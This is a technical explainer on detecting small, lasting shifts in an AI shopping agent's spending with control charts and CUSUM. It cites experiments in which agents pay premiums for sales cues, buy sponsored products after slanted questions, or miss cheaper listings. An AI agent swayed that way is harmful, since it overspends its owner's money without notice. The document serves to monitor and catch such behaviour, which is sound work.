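# Detecting small, lasting shifts in a stream of transactions

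## Why a small, lasting change in spending escapes ordinary alarms

Change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with sequences of measurements whose underlying pattern may change at an unknown time. Engineers developed its standard tools in factories to notice when a machine had begun to cut parts slightly too long or fill containers slightly too full. The same tools apply to a transaction stream, which is one buyer's purchases or payments in the order they happen. The buyer may now be an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to search, choose and pay on somebody's behalf.

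A persistent shift is a lasting change in the average, as opposed to a single odd transaction. In an illustrative example, an agent makes about 100 purchases a month, averaging $40, with a cap of $1,000 per purchase and a monthly budget of $6,000. If it starts to overspend by 5%, a $40 order costs $42 and the monthly total rises from about $4,000 to about $4,200, both well within the limits. A $42 order doesn't look unusual either, because the agent placed plenty of $42 orders before the overspending began. But the excess comes to $2,400 a year, and it continues until somebody notices.

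### The forms it can take

An agent can overspend by paying higher prices for the same goods or by choosing more expensive versions. It can also buy more often, which may leave the average purchase unchanged. Its orders can also drift towards certain sellers, which might cost the owner nothing at first.

Experiments with shopping agents make each of these plausible. One experiment on prices, *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), gave a buying agent a description of a consumer and let it talk to a seller's agent about headphones. Another model then read the conversation and guessed the most the consumer would pay. Its guess rose almost dollar for dollar with the true figure. When the buying agent had instead received a secret dollar budget, the guess rose by only about 21 cents per dollar. The experiment did not test whether sellers then charge more, but a seller with such an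 estimate could.

The evidence is most extensive for agents choosing more expensive versions of a product. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, added one sentence of sales talk to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a premium of about 13%. For Claude Sonnet, it offset less than 2%. A popularity claim may carry real information, so paying the premium is not necessarily a mistake. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran over 80,000 trials on 17 models. Most of the models preferred the cheaper of two items, but when prices and ratings matched, sales cues and offers moved choices by 10 to 60 percentage points in 14 of them. Allouah, Besbes and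 colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that even when listings differed only in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time when the saving was small.

There is only weak evidence on purchase frequency. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions on which language models tended to generate more purchases than the people had made. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) examined seller choice by having models pick among several Amazon sellers of the same product and checking how far price, ratings and the number of reviews explained the pick.

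These experiments record choices at one time, and each trial starts afresh, so none of them measures drift. A bias present from the first day is part of the baseline, the spending pattern the owner takes as normal, and it produces no shift. A shift requires a change, such as sellers adopting a new sales pitch or the owner replacing the agent's underlying model. The closest to direct evidence comes from Allouah and colleagues, who compared a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with its official release. The update moved market share substantially between products and switched the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. But this comparison covers only two points in time, so it doesn't show how often working agents drift in their spending, or how far.

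### Telling a change from ordinary variation

Purchase amounts vary even when spending habits stay the same, so any method has to compare a suspected change with the usual variation. The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. The standard deviation describes how far values typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. For purchases of $16, $18, $20, $22 and $24, the mean is $20 and the standard deviation is about $2.83. When values follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean and 99.7% within three.

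The shift size, written δ, is the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation of one transaction's measured value:

δ = (new mean − old mean) / standard deviation

How hard a shift is to detect depends on δ, the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation, rather than on the percentage change. For the 5% overspender, we can take natural logarithms of the amounts, so that a 5% rise always adds 0.049, whatever the starting price. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0, as they might when the agent buys cheap and expensive things in no particular order, δ is about 0.05. If the owner could compare each price with a reference price for the same item, the amounts would vary much less. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the same 5% rise would give a δ of about 0.5, ten times as large.

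An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or by sounding late. The average run length is the mean number of transactions until an alarm. When nothing has changed, this is the mean wait for a false alarm, so it should be long. The detection delay, ideally short, is the number of transactions between the start of a shift and the alarm. Making an alarm more sensitive shortens the delay but also causes more false alarms, so a delay means little without the false-alarm rate.

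### Caps, budgets and spike detectors

The usual controls on spending are threshold alarms, which compare each transaction or period by itself with a fixed limit. The simplest is a cap per purchase. Under the assumptions above, the $1,000 cap is 3.72 standard deviations above the agent's mean on the logarithmic scale, so one normal purchase in 10,000 would exceed it.

A monthly budget adds purchases together, which helps, but it restarts from zero every month. The agent's monthly total varies by about $520 (one standard deviation) through chance alone, so an extra $200 does not stand out. A budget also can't detect steering that keeps spending under the limit. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a synthetic test in which a shopping assistant questioned simulated buyers. The model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and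 in 70% after questions slanted towards that product. It stayed within budget in all 40 cases.

Spike detectors look for sudden jumps. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses typical thresholds, although it covers what agents cost to run rather than what they buy. It recommends a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alert at 3, with separate detectors for token use at 5 times the session average or workflow costs at twice the historical average. An agent at 1.05 times its average is well below all of these thresholds. AWS also recommends monitoring the bill as a backstop for gradual escalation, but doesn't state how small an escalation that would catch.

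A limit that adapts can be worse than a fixed one for detecting a small, lasting change in spending. In *Development of New Methods for Detection & Control of Credit Card Fraud*, Stotsky (2025) sets the limit for each card payment from a moving average of the cardholder's recent payments. He developed the method on about 24.4 million simulated transactions to detect fraud attacks, which are short bursts of large payments, and following the customer's recent habits makes sense for that purpose. But if spending rose by a lasting 5%, the moving average would also rise by 5% and raise the limit, so the overspending would come to count as normal.

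### The Shewhart chart, and what it misses

Walter Shewhart's control chart, designed for manufacturing, is a threshold alarm with statistically chosen limits. It plots measurements in order, with a centre line at the baseline mean and limits 3 standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to investigate.

For independent transactions, the average run length is 1/p, where p is the probability that a transaction falls outside the limits. With no shift, p is about 0.0027, which gives a false alarm every 370 transactions on average. An upward shift moves the whole bell curve towards the upper limit, which increases p. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the values in the middle column below for no shift and for shifts of 0.5 and above, and the rest are calculated with the same formula. The right-hand column is for a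 single upper limit at 3.72 standard deviations, like the agent's cap, which cuts false alarms to one per 10,000 transactions.

| Lasting upward shift (standard deviations) | Mean wait with limits at ±3 | Mean wait with one upper limit at 3.72 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 366 | 8,200 |
| 0.1 | 353 | 6,800 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 44 | 305 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 23 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4 |

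The chart detects large shifts easily, but it is close to useless for the small ones at the top of the table. With limits at ±3, a shift of 0.05 shortens the wait for an alarm from 370 transactions to 366. With the higher limit, a shift of 0.1 takes about 6,800 transactions to detect. At 100 purchases a month, the 5% overspender would run for nearly seven years before reaching the cap, overspending by about $16,000 in that time.

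An alarm would also be weak evidence of a shift. The chance of at least one alarm in the first 1,000 transactions after a shift of 0.1 is about 14%, compared with just under 10% if nothing had changed. An owner who investigated every alarm would mostly find ordinary expensive purchases.

Lowering the limit does not solve the problem. Catching a shift of 0.1 standard deviations within 100 transactions on average would require a limit of about 2.43 standard deviations, which would produce a false alarm every 131 transactions on average. *A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps* (2010) reaches the same conclusion about Shewhart charts for shifts of 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations, even with perfectly normal data.

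A threshold alarm compares each transaction with a limit, and a transaction within the limit has no effect on later checks. After a shift of 0.1, 54 transactions in 100 lie above the old mean instead of 50, but no single transaction can reveal that imbalance. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, describes ignoring earlier values in this way as throwing away useful information in recent history. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) gives the same explanation for why a chart that checks each observation separately stays insensitive until a shift is large enough to push a single observation over the limit.

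The loss is visible even when the shift is not especially small. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which the standard deviation is 5 and the mean jumps from 50 to 56.5 after the seventh observation. All eight later observations lie above the old mean, the highest at about 60.2. The upper limit is 65, so the chart gives no signal. The run of high points would make anybody looking at the plot suspicious, but the rule does not use it.

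Two obvious fixes help only a little. The first is to average transactions in groups before comparing them with a limit, since averages scatter less than single values. For a shift of one standard deviation, using groups of five cuts the mean delay from 44 measurements to about 22. But this method still checks each group in isolation, as it did each transaction, so it can miss smaller shifts. Bourazas simulated ten groups of five before a shift of 0.2 and ten after it, and no group crossed the limits.

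The other fix is to add rules about runs. The Western Electric rules, which the company codified for its factories in 1956, also raise an alarm when, for instance, eight points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. The chart then takes account of several recent points instead of only the latest one, but false alarms become more frequent. With all four basic rules in force, the average wait for a false alarm drops from 370 observations to about 92.

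### Where the better methods came from

Shewhart introduced his chart in 1924, in a memorandum of about one page, while working on the reliability of telephone equipment. Engineers had found that adjusting a process after every deviation made its output more variable, and the chart gave them a rule for when to leave it alone. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which weighs the evidence for two hypotheses after each observation and stops once it is strong enough. E. S. Page of Cambridge published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in *Biometrika* in 1954, according to the encyclopaedia article *CUSUM*. Page's chart adds up deviations above a small allowance and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative, which makes it mathematically the same as Wald's test with a restart. In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed plotting a running average that gives older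 observations progressively less weight. He called it a geometric moving average, but most people now call it an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA.

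## Choosing what to measure in each transaction

Page's and Roberts's charts both work on a list of numbers, one for each transaction or each day. The owner's choice of what those numbers record matters more than the choice of chart, because it determines the shift size δ. For the same 5% overspending, δ is 0.038 in a chart of dollar amounts and 0.49 in a chart of prices relative to a reference. The number of transactions needed for detection is roughly proportional to 1/δ², so this thirteenfold difference can mean detecting the overspending in weeks instead of years. No algorithm can make up for the difference, because it has only the recorded numbers to work with.

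The measure also determines which kinds of overspending a chart can detect. A chart of prices stays flat if the agent buys twice as many things at fair prices.

### Dollar amounts and their logarithms

The simplest measure is the amount of each purchase in dollars. The illustrative agent's purchases average $40, and the logarithms of the amounts have an assumed standard deviation of 1.0. If those logarithms follow a bell curve, the amounts themselves are lognormal, which means that most purchases are small and a few are very large. The median purchase is then about $24. A standard formula gives the standard deviation in dollars, with σ for the standard deviation of the logarithms:

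standard deviation = mean × √(e^(σ²) − 1) = $40 × √(e − 1) ≈ $52.43

A 5% rise adds $2 to the mean, so:

δ = 2 / 52.43 ≈ 0.038

On the logarithmic scale, the change is ln(1.05) ≈ 0.0488:

δ = 0.0488 / 1.0 ≈ 0.049

Taking logarithms therefore increases δ by about 28% without requiring more data. The gain is larger when amounts vary more. With a σ of 1.5, δ would be about 0.017 in dollars and 0.033 in logarithms. Logarithms also limit the influence of a single large order. A $1,000 purchase lies 18 standard deviations above the mean in dollars, enough to set off almost any chart, but only 3.7 above it on the logarithmic scale. A later section deals with the outliers that remain. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the owner has to subtract a refund from the purchase it reverses instead of entering it separately.

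A chart of logarithms, however, can miss extra spending that comes from a few very large purchases. Suppose that once a month the agent turns a $200 order into a $400 one and leaves its other 99 purchases unchanged. Monthly spending rises by $200, the same 5% as before. The mean in dollars still rises by $2, so δ is still about 0.038. But the mean logarithm rises by only ln(2)/100, or about 0.007, a seventh of what a 5% rise in every purchase would produce.

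An increase in spending may not show up on the chart at all. If the standard deviation of the logarithms rose from 1.0 to about 1.05 while their mean stayed the same, the average purchase would cost 5% more, but the average on the chart would not move. A small increase in spending can also move the chart too much. If every purchase under $5 doubled in price, the mean logarithm would rise by 0.04, nearly as much as if every purchase cost 5% more, but the extra cost would be only about $20 a month.

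An owner who cares about the total bill should therefore track a dollar measure, such as weekly spending, alongside the logarithms. Of these measures, only a dollar total changes when purchases become more frequent but stay the same size.

### Prices compared with a reference price

Most of the variation in purchase amounts has nothing to do with overspending. The agent buys printer paper one day and a monitor the next. Dividing each price by a reference price for the same item removes that variation, and the measure becomes:

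ln(price paid / reference price)

A $42 order with a reference price of $40 scores 0.049, and so does a $420 order with a reference price of $400. If these scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, as the running example assumes, then:

δ = 0.0488 / 0.10 ≈ 0.49

Together, the two assumptions imply that item choice accounts for almost all the variation in the logged amounts. If item choice and overpayment vary independently, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the variance of the logged amounts, which is 1.0² = 1.00. Overpayment contributes 0.10² = 0.01, or 1%, and item choice contributes the other 99%.

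The benefit depends on how good the reference is. With a standard deviation of 0.05, δ would be 0.98, and with 0.30 it would be 0.16. Errors in the reference price also add variation. If the reference prices were typically off by 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, the combined standard deviation would be √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14 and δ would drop to about 0.35. That would still be seven times the value for plain logarithms, so even a rough reference price is worth collecting.

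The source of the reference price determines what the measure can detect. The price the seller quoted before checkout is easy to record, and comparing it with the final charge reveals added fees and substitutions. But that comparison can't show whether the quote itself was too high. This matters if sellers set quotes by what they learn about the buyer, as the headphone experiment by Alavi and Nozari suggests they could. Prices from other sellers avoid this problem if the program collecting them doesn't disclose whom it is shopping for. The price the owner paid last time could also serve as the reference, but general inflation would then look like overspending.

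Comparing each price with a reference price for exactly the same item also misses an agent that switches to more expensive versions, because their reference prices are higher too. In the experiment by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes accepted a 13% premium for a popularity claim. An agent that did this in two purchases out of five would overspend by about 5%, even though each of those purchases could match its own list price exactly. To catch this, the reference has to be the price of a product that would have met the owner's request, such as the cheapest listing with the required features and an acceptable rating. That reference takes more judgement to define, and the scores will probably vary more.

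The measure needs itemised receipts, because a basket total has no single reference price. It also leaves out one-off services and custom work that nobody else sells. Those purchases can be tracked on a chart of logarithms, although δ is smaller there.

### How often the agent buys, and from whom

Buying too often calls for a count. The agent's 100 purchases a month come to about 3.3 a day. If purchases happen independently at a steady average rate, the daily count follows the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 1.83. An agent that buys 5% more often adds about 0.17 purchases a day:

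δ = 0.17 / 1.83 ≈ 0.09 per day

This δ is per day rather than per transaction, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Five extra purchases in a month raise the monthly count by 0.5 of its standard deviation. A 5% price rise moves the monthly average of the logarithms by 0.49 of its standard deviation, so the two shifts are about equally hard to detect.

Real agents' purchase counts may not follow a Poisson distribution. Counts vary less than Poisson predicts if an agent reorders supplies on a schedule, which makes shifts easier to detect, and vary more if it buys in bursts whenever a project starts. The count should also rise by 5% if the owner assigns 5% more errands, so purchases per completed errand is often the better measure. An agent that splits one order into two raises the count without spending more, but the average amount falls, so splitting is easy to recognise when both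 charts are available.

A drift towards one seller or category shows up in its share of purchases. Each purchase scores 1 if it goes to that seller and 0 if it doesn't. With a usual share of 20%, the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and a rise to 25% gives:

δ = 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125

Of the measures here, only this one can detect steering that costs nothing at first. The owner has to choose in advance which seller or category to track, because the seller that has grown most out of 50 will often have grown by chance.

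| Measure | Shift size in the example | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in dollars | 0.038 for a 5% rise | a higher average purchase, including a few very large ones | more purchases of the same size |
| Logarithm of the amount | 0.049 for a 5% rise | a rise spread over most purchases | more purchases; extra spending in a few large orders |
| Price relative to a reference for the same item | 0.49 for a 5% rise | paying too much for an item | dearer versions, unneeded items, more purchases |
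| Purchases per day | 0.09 per day for 5% more purchases | more frequent buying | higher prices and dearer versions |
| Share going to one seller | 0.125 for a rise from 20% to 25% | steering towards that seller | overspending that leaves the share unchanged |

### How much AI agents vary when nothing has changed

The standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.10 are assumptions. The closest measurements for real AI agents are of their running costs, not their purchases. Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and several researchers have had coding agents repeat the same job to see how much the bill varies.

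Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran an agent based on the model Kimi K3 2,700 times. He wrote 12 descriptions of each of five bug-fixing tasks from a standard benchmark, and ran each description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort. The median geometric standard deviation of cost among repeats of a single setting was 1.34. If the logarithms of cost follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of runs at a setting with this spread cost between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34. The standard deviation of the logarithms is ln(1.34) ≈ 0.29, so the δ of a 5% rise is about 0.17, between the two values in the running example.

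Two other experiments fit this figure well. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. With four draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.29, the largest would on average be just under twice the smallest. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran 660 trials with Anthropic's Claude Code and found that 9.7% of them differed by more than 50% from the median of their ten repeats. The same bell curve predicts about 9%.

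The bell curve fits extreme runs poorly. Bai and colleagues also report that token counts for runs of the same task differed by a factor of up to 30. On Smékal's scale, that gap would be nearly 12 standard deviations, so an owner can expect an occasional run that a bell curve would almost never produce.

These experiments also give an empirical reason for taking logarithms. Across Smékal's settings, the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the mean cost, with a slope of 1.08 when he plotted both on logarithmic scales. If the slope were exactly 1, the logarithms would vary by the same amount at every cost level, which is what a chart with fixed limits needs. With a slope of 1.08, the relative spread would grow by about 13% as the typical cost rose from about $0.12 per run at low thinking effort to $0.56 at maximum.

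The figure of 0.29 applies to repeats of the same task, whereas a working agent gets a different task each time. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four, the median error was 161%. The error dropped to 36% after one trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, and to 25% after ten. The owner can use the trial run as a reference price, a rough estimate of what this task costs, so that the comparison no longer mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

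Innocent changes can produce larger shifts than the overspending the owner is looking for. When Smékal cut a full task description down to a bare user story (a few sentences on what the user wants), spending rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task. The average rise is about 0.9 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale, five times the shift from 5% overspending. The shorter description had no clear effect on how often the agent solved the task, and no measurable effect on the run-to-run spread. An owner who started writing shorter instructions would therefore see a large, lasting rise in the bill even though the agent had not changed. The code an agent works on also affects spending. Trivedi and Schmitt compared tidier and messier versions of software that behaved identically, and the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on the tidier versions. A codebase that slowly becomes messier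 could therefore raise costs by more than 5%. The record for each run should include the type of task, the form of the instructions and the model settings, so that the owner can compare similar runs.

The unit of measurement also matters. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the same resource use costs different amounts under different model versions, price dates and billing rules. A chart in dollars jumps when the provider changes its prices, while a chart of tokens does not. But a plain token count can hide changes that have a large effect on the bill. In Smékal's runs, text the model wrote made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost, since most of the rest was text the model had already read, which the provider billed at a reduced rate. If the model wrote 10% more, the bill would rise by about 5% and the token count by less than 0.3%.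 Those proportions are specific to one price list, but under any price list the owner can avoid both problems by multiplying the count of each type of token by a fixed price. The total then reflects changes in the agent's behaviour but not in the provider's prices.

### Streams of very small payments

Public data on purchases by software come mainly from x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare incubated. A server answers a request with a price, the buyer's program signs a payment, and an intermediary settles it on a public blockchain, usually in a digital token tied to the dollar. Anyone can count the payments, though the blockchain doesn't record whether an AI agent made them.

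*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 136.7 million payments by 491,587 payers on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, over 280 days to June 2026. About 21% were fictitious, such as wallets paying themselves, and another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. The other 15% or so reached a party outside any group the researchers could identify. It is possible that few of the remaining payers are AI agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-data company TRM Labs, removes suspicious flows from x402 payments on three blockchains and attributes between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value to agents.

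The mean in the census is 278 payments per payer, but that says little about a typical payer. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all payers make equally many payments to 1 when one payer makes them all. Here it is 0.987, and it puts a ceiling on the median. For a given median, the coefficient is highest when the lower half of payers make one payment each, the upper half make exactly the median number, and a single payer makes all the rest. Working this through gives:

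median ≤ 4 × mean × (1 − Gini) − 3 = 4 × 278.1 × (1 − 0.98702) − 3 ≈ 11

At least half of the payers therefore made 11 payments or fewer in nine months. This is consistent with Ling and colleagues' finding that 73% of payers were active on only one day. Eleven payments are too few to establish a baseline, let alone detect a 5% change in it.

More recent averages are higher, but a few extremely active wallets can still dominate them. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.6 million payments by 16,892 buyers on Base in 30 days, or 689 per buyer, averaging 5.5 cents each. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain-data vendor Bitquery, describes one wallet that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days. The charts in the following sections suit regular buyers with long records, which most x402 payers are not.

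Many sellers charge a fixed price per call. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges one cent per web-scraping query, and Bitquery counted 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent on the Polygon blockchain in August 2026. A chart of payment amounts is of little use when the price is fixed, because the standard deviation is zero and δ is undefined. A simple rule can catch a price increase on the first payment, but the chart won't reveal that an agent is making twice as many calls as it needs, since each payment is still the same amount.

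The overspending comes from extra calls, so the owner should count calls. If an agent made 1,000 independent one-cent calls a day, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 32, and 5% more calls would give a δ of 50/32 ≈ 1.6 per day, large enough to detect within days. But calls tend to come in bunches, because one task can require hundreds of them. If the daily count had a standard deviation of 300, δ would be only 0.17. Calls per completed task would probably vary less. An hourly chart, unlike a daily one, would also have to allow for the strong day-and-night rhythm that Ling and colleagues found among regular payers of advertised services.

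An agent that uses several fixed-price services can also overspend by choosing the more expensive ones more often. Suppose half its calls cost a tenth of a cent and half cost one cent. If the share of one-cent calls grew to 53%, spending would rise by about 5%. The amounts take only two values, so charts of the dollar amount, its logarithm and the share of one-cent calls all have the same δ of 0.03/0.5 = 0.06. The share is the easiest to interpret.

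Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* separates consumer-sized purchases on somebody's behalf, such as a flight, from payments between programs, which usually come to well under a dollar. Some agents will make both, and putting them on one chart can hide a change in the purchases. If the illustrative agent also made 10,000 one-cent calls a month, they would add only $100 to its $4,000 of purchases but supply 99% of the points. A 5% rise in the price of the purchases would then move the mean logarithm by about 0.0006 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 if the purchases had their own chart. The imbalance was extreme in the wider set of transfers that Ling and colleagues examined, which use the same signing method as x402, with 0.04% of the transfers carrying 89% of the value. The owner should sort payments by kind and keep a separate chart for each.

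## Running a CUSUM chart

A CUSUM chart adds up how far each transaction lies above normal, so the total of many small excesses can reach a limit that none would reach alone. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for the method, compares it to golf scoring, where a player subtracts par from the strokes taken at each hole and adds up the differences. Par varies between holes, as reference prices vary between items, but the running score stays comparable.

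The first step is to put every measured value on a common scale:

x = (measured value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

Paying $44 for an item with a reference price of $40 gives x = ln(44/40)/0.10 ≈ 0.95, using a baseline mean of zero and the assumed standard deviation of 0.10.

### Adding up the deviations

The simplest CUSUM chart plots a running total of deviations from a target. ISO gives the voltages of 40 motors with a target of 10 volts. All of them lie inside the limits of a Shewhart chart, and a plot of them looks like noise. But the running total rises to +23 by the 15th motor, falls to −11 by the 32nd and rises to +11 by the 40th. The average voltages in those three stretches are about 11.5, 8.0 and 12.8.

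A plain total is good for looking back over data, but it makes a poor alarm. Chance alone carries it further and further from zero, so a limit that suited the first month would be far too tight a year later. In Page's chart, the allowance, k, and the reset at zero keep the sum low while spending is normal:

S⁺ = max(0, previous S⁺ + x − k)

The chart signals a rise when S⁺ > h, where h is the decision limit. A second sum looks for falls in the same way, with the same alarm rule:

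S⁻ = max(0, previous S⁻ − x − k)

Both sums start at zero. The table shows the upper sum for 11 purchases, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Purchase | x | x − k | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
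| 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the eleventh purchase. No value exceeds 3, so a Shewhart chart would not have raised one. The last seven values average about 1.3, so each adds an average of about 0.8 to the upper sum after the allowance is subtracted. The lower sum reaches 0.3 on the second purchase and is otherwise zero.

Without the reset, the sum would keep falling during normal purchases, so the longer an agent had behaved normally, the longer its overspending would go unnoticed. With k = 0.5, a month of 100 normal purchases would take the sum to about −50. A shift of one standard deviation adds only 0.5 per purchase on average, so the sum would need another 100 purchases just to get back to zero.

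The reset discards no evidence of a shift. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* shows that S⁺ always equals the sum without resets minus that sum's lowest value so far. In the example, the sum without resets would have reached its lowest value, −1.8, after the fourth purchase and ended at 4.0, so S⁺ ends at 5.8.

### Why the allowance is half the shift

The recursion follows from a comparison of two hypotheses about each transaction. If nothing has changed, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a shift of size δ, it follows the same curve with a mean of δ. The likelihood ratio is the height of the second curve at x divided by the height of the first, and its logarithm is:

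ln(likelihood ratio) = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δ × (x − δ/2)

The log likelihood ratio is positive when x is above δ/2, where the two curves cross, and negative when x is below it. For independent transactions the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing the total by δ gives the sum of x − δ/2 over the transactions, which is the sum in the chart with k = δ/2. The log likelihood ratio averages −δ²/2 per transaction before the shift and +δ²/2 after it, so the sum tends to fall while spending is normal and rise once it has shifted.

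Wald's sequential test adds up the same logarithms. It stops when the total reaches either an upper limit, which means accepting the shift, or a lower limit, which means accepting that nothing has changed. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) recounts Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's 1948 proof that, with independent data and two fully specified hypotheses, no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

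Monitoring has to continue even if spending has been normal so far, so Page restarted the test each time it accepted "no change". He also set the lower limit at zero, so that the test restarts as soon as the evidence favors "no change". According to *Change Detection Algorithms*, he chose zero by intuition, and formal proofs came later.

The derivation also shows that a decision limit of h corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^(δh), which is e⁵ ≈ 148 for a chart with δ = 1 and h = 5. The chart signals when the ratio exceeds this value. In the worked example, the last seven values are about 330 times as likely under a shift of one standard deviation as under no shift. This ratio is not the odds that the agent has changed, because it is calculated from the starting point that makes a shift look most likely and doesn't account for how rare shifts are.

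### Setting the decision limit

Once k is fixed, h determines both the wait for a false alarm and the detection delay. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length of a one-sided chart that starts at zero:

average run length ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

Δ is the average change in the sum per transaction, before any resets. The sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots its limits, and the 1.166 corrects for this. When Δ is zero, the formula reduces to b².

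Setting δ = 0 gives the wait for a false alarm. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, Δ is −0.5 and b is 6.166, so the wait is about 940 transactions. A shift of one standard deviation makes Δ +0.5, and the delay is about 10 transactions. By ISO's figures, a Shewhart chart with a single upper limit at 3 standard deviations gives a false alarm every 741 observations and takes 44 to detect the same shift. The CUSUM detects the shift about four times as fast and gives fewer false alarms.

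To choose h, the owner sets k to half the shift worth detecting, decides how often to tolerate a false alarm, and raises h until the formula with δ = 0 gives that average interval between false alarms. For the 5% overspender on reference prices, δ is about 0.5, so k is 0.25. If the owner accepts one false alarm per 1,000 purchases, or about one every ten months, the formula gives h ≈ 8.58, and the more exact table that Bourazas reproduces gives 8.585. The chart then detects the overspending after about 32 purchases on average. At 100 purchases a month, that takes about ten days, during which the overspending costs about $64.

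Raising h makes false alarms rarer and delays detection only slightly, because the wait for a false alarm grows roughly exponentially with h while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. In the same chart, raising h to 9.93 doubles the wait to 2,000 purchases and lengthens the delay from 32 purchases to 38.

These are averages, and ISO warns that individual waits vary widely. If the average wait for a false alarm is 1,000 purchases, there is roughly a 10% chance of one in the first 100 and a 37% chance of none in the first 1,000. The formula also becomes less accurate as k grows. Compared with Bourazas's table, it overstates a wait of 1,000 by less than 1% at k = 0.5 and by about 6% at k = 1. Free software, such as the spc package for the statistics language R, computes more exact values.

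### The textbook setting and a shift of 0.1

Many textbooks suggest k = 0.5 with h at 4 or 5, a setting meant for shifts of about one standard deviation. It detects much smaller shifts very poorly. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, one side of the chart signals after about 415 transactions when there is a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, and after about 940 when there is no shift.

The allowance is five times the shift, so the sum still tends to fall after the shift, by 0.4 per transaction instead of 0.5, and reaches the limit only through a chance run of high values. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a shift: over 415 transactions, the chart would signal about 63% of the time with the shift and about 36% without it.

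Wald's test has a similar weakness. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of work by the statistician Gary Lorden, notes that the test can perform poorly when the truth lies between its two hypotheses. It may then need many more observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size. A shift of 0.1 lies between "no shift" and the shift of 1 that the textbook chart is built to find.

Retuning the chart to k = 0.05 and h ≈ 19.7 helps, giving a false alarm about every 1,000 transactions and a delay of about 243 transactions for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. But such a shift is hard to find with any setting. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, plot a simulated sequence in which the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 values. The rise can't be seen by eye, and a related method that also accumulates evidence took about 500 more values to signal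 it. This was a single run, so it doesn't measure the average delay.

### Rises, falls and a head start

An owner worried only about overspending can run the upper sum alone. Running both sums produces more false alarms, because either can signal by chance. Bourazas gives the rule for combining them:

1 / two-sided run length = 1 / upper run length + 1 / lower run length

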